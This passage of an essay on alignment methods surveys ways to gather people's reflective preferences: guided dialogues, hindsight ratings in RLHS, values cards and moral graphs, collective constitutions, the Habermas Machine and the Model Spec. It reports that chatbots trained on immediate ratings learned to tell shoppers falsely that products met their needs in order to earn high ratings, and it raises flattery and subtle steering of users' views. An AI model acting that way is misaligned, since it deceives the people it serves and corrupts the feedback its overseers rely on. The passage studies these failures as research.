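However, the benefit of the dialogue depends on the task. For the Moral Machine accidents, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's ordinary choices reached 79% accuracy, which was better than the guided dialogue. The dialogue took 18 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 accidents took 12, so labelling 30 would take about seven. In the farming game, 30 labels gave only 59% accuracy, and the dialogue did better.

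Accuracy also can't show that the dialogue brought people closer to their considered views. They labelled the test cases just after talking to the chatbot, so if it had persuaded them to rely on features that a language model recognises easily, the predictions would have improved too.

### Rating advice after its result is known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately is partly predicting how it will turn out, so a chatbot can get a better rating by making her too optimistic. For example, a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper who needs 8K resolution that a particular television has it, and she rates the conversation highly before the television arrives.

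Their remedy is to show the evaluator a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation. After the shopper chooses, a second model predicts what she would find when the television arrived. The simulator may be wrong, but it doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the chatbots, and those who bought something later learned whether it met their requirement. The value score below is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

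| Result for shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first row would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. The other rows are good evidence that feedback can improve when people know more, although the training ratings came from another language model playing the shopper, and only the final test used real people.

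Participants also received their requirements from the researchers, and it is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution. With the bakery, though, the simulator would have to predict whether the business survives, and someone would have to decide whether to check after six months or five years. If the simulator underestimates bakeries' chances, the chatbot will learn to discourage good plans. Hindsight can also make sound advice look bad when the person was just unlucky. The training made the model more truthful but barely changed its score on a separate test of sycophancy, which fell from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

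### Collecting values instead of picks

Developers could also ask people directly what a good answer should take into account. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this with 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Each participant chose one of three hard questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how ChatGPT should respond.

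If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what they had paid attention to when making similar choices themselves. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the person could edit. According to Edelman and colleagues, some people who at first wanted the reply to quote the Bible ended up listing considerations such as chances for the girl to talk to trusted mentors. Someone who disagrees with them about abortion might well accept such considerations.

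In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They called the result a moral graph. To find the leading values, they used PageRank, which also counts indirect support. If people think value A is wiser than B, and C is wiser than A, then the support for A over B also counts toward C.

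The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop. Participants typically finished in 15 minutes, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position.

The weak point is the stories, which the researchers designed to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. They accept that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by also writing an equally good story in which the person moves the other way. If participants called both moves wiser, the arrow in the graph would reflect GPT-4's stories more than the participants' values. A graph built mostly from one-way stories would also have few loops, whatever people thought.

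Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested whether people would prefer a chatbot trained on the graph. People who approve of a value's position on the graph might not approve of how a model applies that value.

### Letting the public write the rules

In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, written principles replace many human labels. A language model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let 1,002 Americans supply the principles. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unusable entries. Participants cast 38,252 votes, choosing "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure".

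Because a simple count would let a large group outvote a small one, the researchers grouped voters with similar opinions together, forming two groups, and multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in the larger group but only 60% of the smaller group agreed, it would score 0.60.

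About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine areas tested than one trained on Anthropic's, and did as well in language and mathematics. People who compared the two models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

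*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares partly answers this objection, because a small group can block a statement. But the statements that survive tend to be ones hardly anyone would reject. Klingefjord and colleagues quote "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which would not help with the bakery. Principles in favour of kindness and honesty might both pass easily, but they can conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the model to settle such conflicts.

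Participants also voted on an average of 34 statements each without discussing them, so their votes resemble ordinary survey answers about general rules more than the results of deliberation.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that has people respond to one another's views. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses those predictions to run a simulated election. Members then rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner. The machine writes new versions for them to rank, and they choose between the new winner and the earlier one.

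The original experiments took place in Britain in 2023 with 5,734 participants, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and they liked the statements better after a round of criticism.

However, people can approve of the same statement without agreeing about what to do. The machine learned from participants' rankings which wording they would accept, so it could succeed by finding a sentence vague enough for everyone to read in their own way. People who still disagree after thinking hard also have considered views. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

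Tessler and colleagues give a real example of slower deliberation, about how the American system decides who should get a kidney. In the early 2000s, critics thought the system might be unfair to older patients and neglect medical urgency. Many rounds of public consultation with patients, experts and advocates led to a new formula that weighed ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

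### Whose views do written principles express?

Companies write most of the principles themselves. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that a readable text gives outsiders something concrete to question and improve. That is an advantage over a file of labels, which doesn't show why people chose as they did.

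OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec with public opinion, using people's rankings of answers from the study that also produced *CoVal*. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The model had already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

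OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. The document therefore reflects the staff's considered views, informed by other people's rankings. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged cases without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would give participants more time to deliberate.

Edelman and colleagues see a danger in broadly worded principles. They imagine a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. *C3AI* (2025) similarly cites earlier research which found that a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

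It is also unclear how closely a model follows the principles in its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. So even if the public spent months agreeing on a principle about honest advice, a model trained on it might still flatter the baker.

### Whose reflection is it?

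In several of these methods, an AI chooses the follow-up questions, suggests reasons or writes the summary. Kanwal and Tran say that asking people about their preferences intervenes in how those preferences form, and this is especially true of a chatbot that offers suggestions. At least five of Blair and colleagues' participants reconsidered what "respectful" meant after the chatbot proposed other features. They may have noticed something that mattered to them, or just accepted an idea that sounded reasonable. Edelman and colleagues say that how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation is an unsolved problem.

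Researchers could measure the steering by randomly assigning people to chatbots that make different suggestions. If one group ends up valuing candour and the other warmth, the difference shows how much their conclusions depend on the chatbot. Human interviewers can steer people too, but a company that uses one model for every interview would push everyone the same way, and more interviews wouldn't average out the error.

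Reflection can also make people's answers more consistent without bringing them closer to what they actually think. In Benjamin and colleagues' study, students became much more consistent within a session but only slightly more likely to give the same answers weeks later. In Blair and colleagues' study, one participant decided several hard accident scenarios on "first instinct" or "vibes". If a system requires reasons, such a person will supply some, and the system may then apply them to cases where her instinct would have gone the other way.

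### Has anyone gone back to ask?

Liang and colleagues checked whether people regretted a purchase, but only minutes after they made it. Klingefjord and colleagues asked people about their value's place in the finished graph, and the Habermas Machine's users compared two statements at the end of the same exercise. None of these checks shows whether people would give the same answer a month later. Blair and colleagues tested their reward models only on labels from the same session. OpenAI didn't show participants its final changes to the Model Spec.

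*CoVal* came closer, because 685 of its original participants returned to questions they had seen before. But Hitzig and colleagues had them rank new answers and didn't ask whether they still stood by their earlier ratings of features. The returning PRISM participants did endorse the wishes they had written 22 months earlier, but those wishes were general and had been written without guided reflection.

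To check this properly, researchers would bring people back after a month and ask them to judge the same cases again, without the chatbot and before seeing their earlier answers. They would also need a comparison group that had labelled the cases without guidance. If the guided group's answers changed at least as much as the comparison group's, the extra conversation would have added little except an explanation.

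### What reflection would cost

AI can make some of this work faster, but participants in a deliberation still have to read, write and come back, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. Some may not want to. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical about AI. A process that deters sceptics will under-represent their views about how AI should behave.

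A large AI company could easily afford to pay people to reflect before they judge. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Fifteen minutes of reflection on each would take 8,250 hours and cost about $128,000 at $15.50 an hour, the minimum rate for the people who compared Huang and colleagues' models. But that would buy only one person's view of each prompt, and the company would need new judgements as its models' answers changed.

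A developer could instead ask a sample of annotators to reflect, then use the results to correct the other labels. In the earlier bakery example, the warm reply got 56% of the labels, although only 40% of annotators would favour it on reflection. This was mainly because 30% of those who would favour the warning on reflection had ticked the warm reply. Suppose 330 annotators label the pair and then reflect for 15 minutes each, which takes about 80 hours in total. Around 200 of them will end up favouring the warning, enough to estimate the 30% to within about six points. If the error rate among those who would favour the warm reply on reflection is known, the corrected share for the warm reply falls between 34% and 45%, so the warning wins across the whole range.

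The correction is unnecessary for this one pair because the sample's reflective answers already favour the warning. It saves money only if annotators make the same mistake at a similar rate on other pairs that set warmth against candour. The company would have to test that on several more pairs, with different annotators and preferably a different guide.
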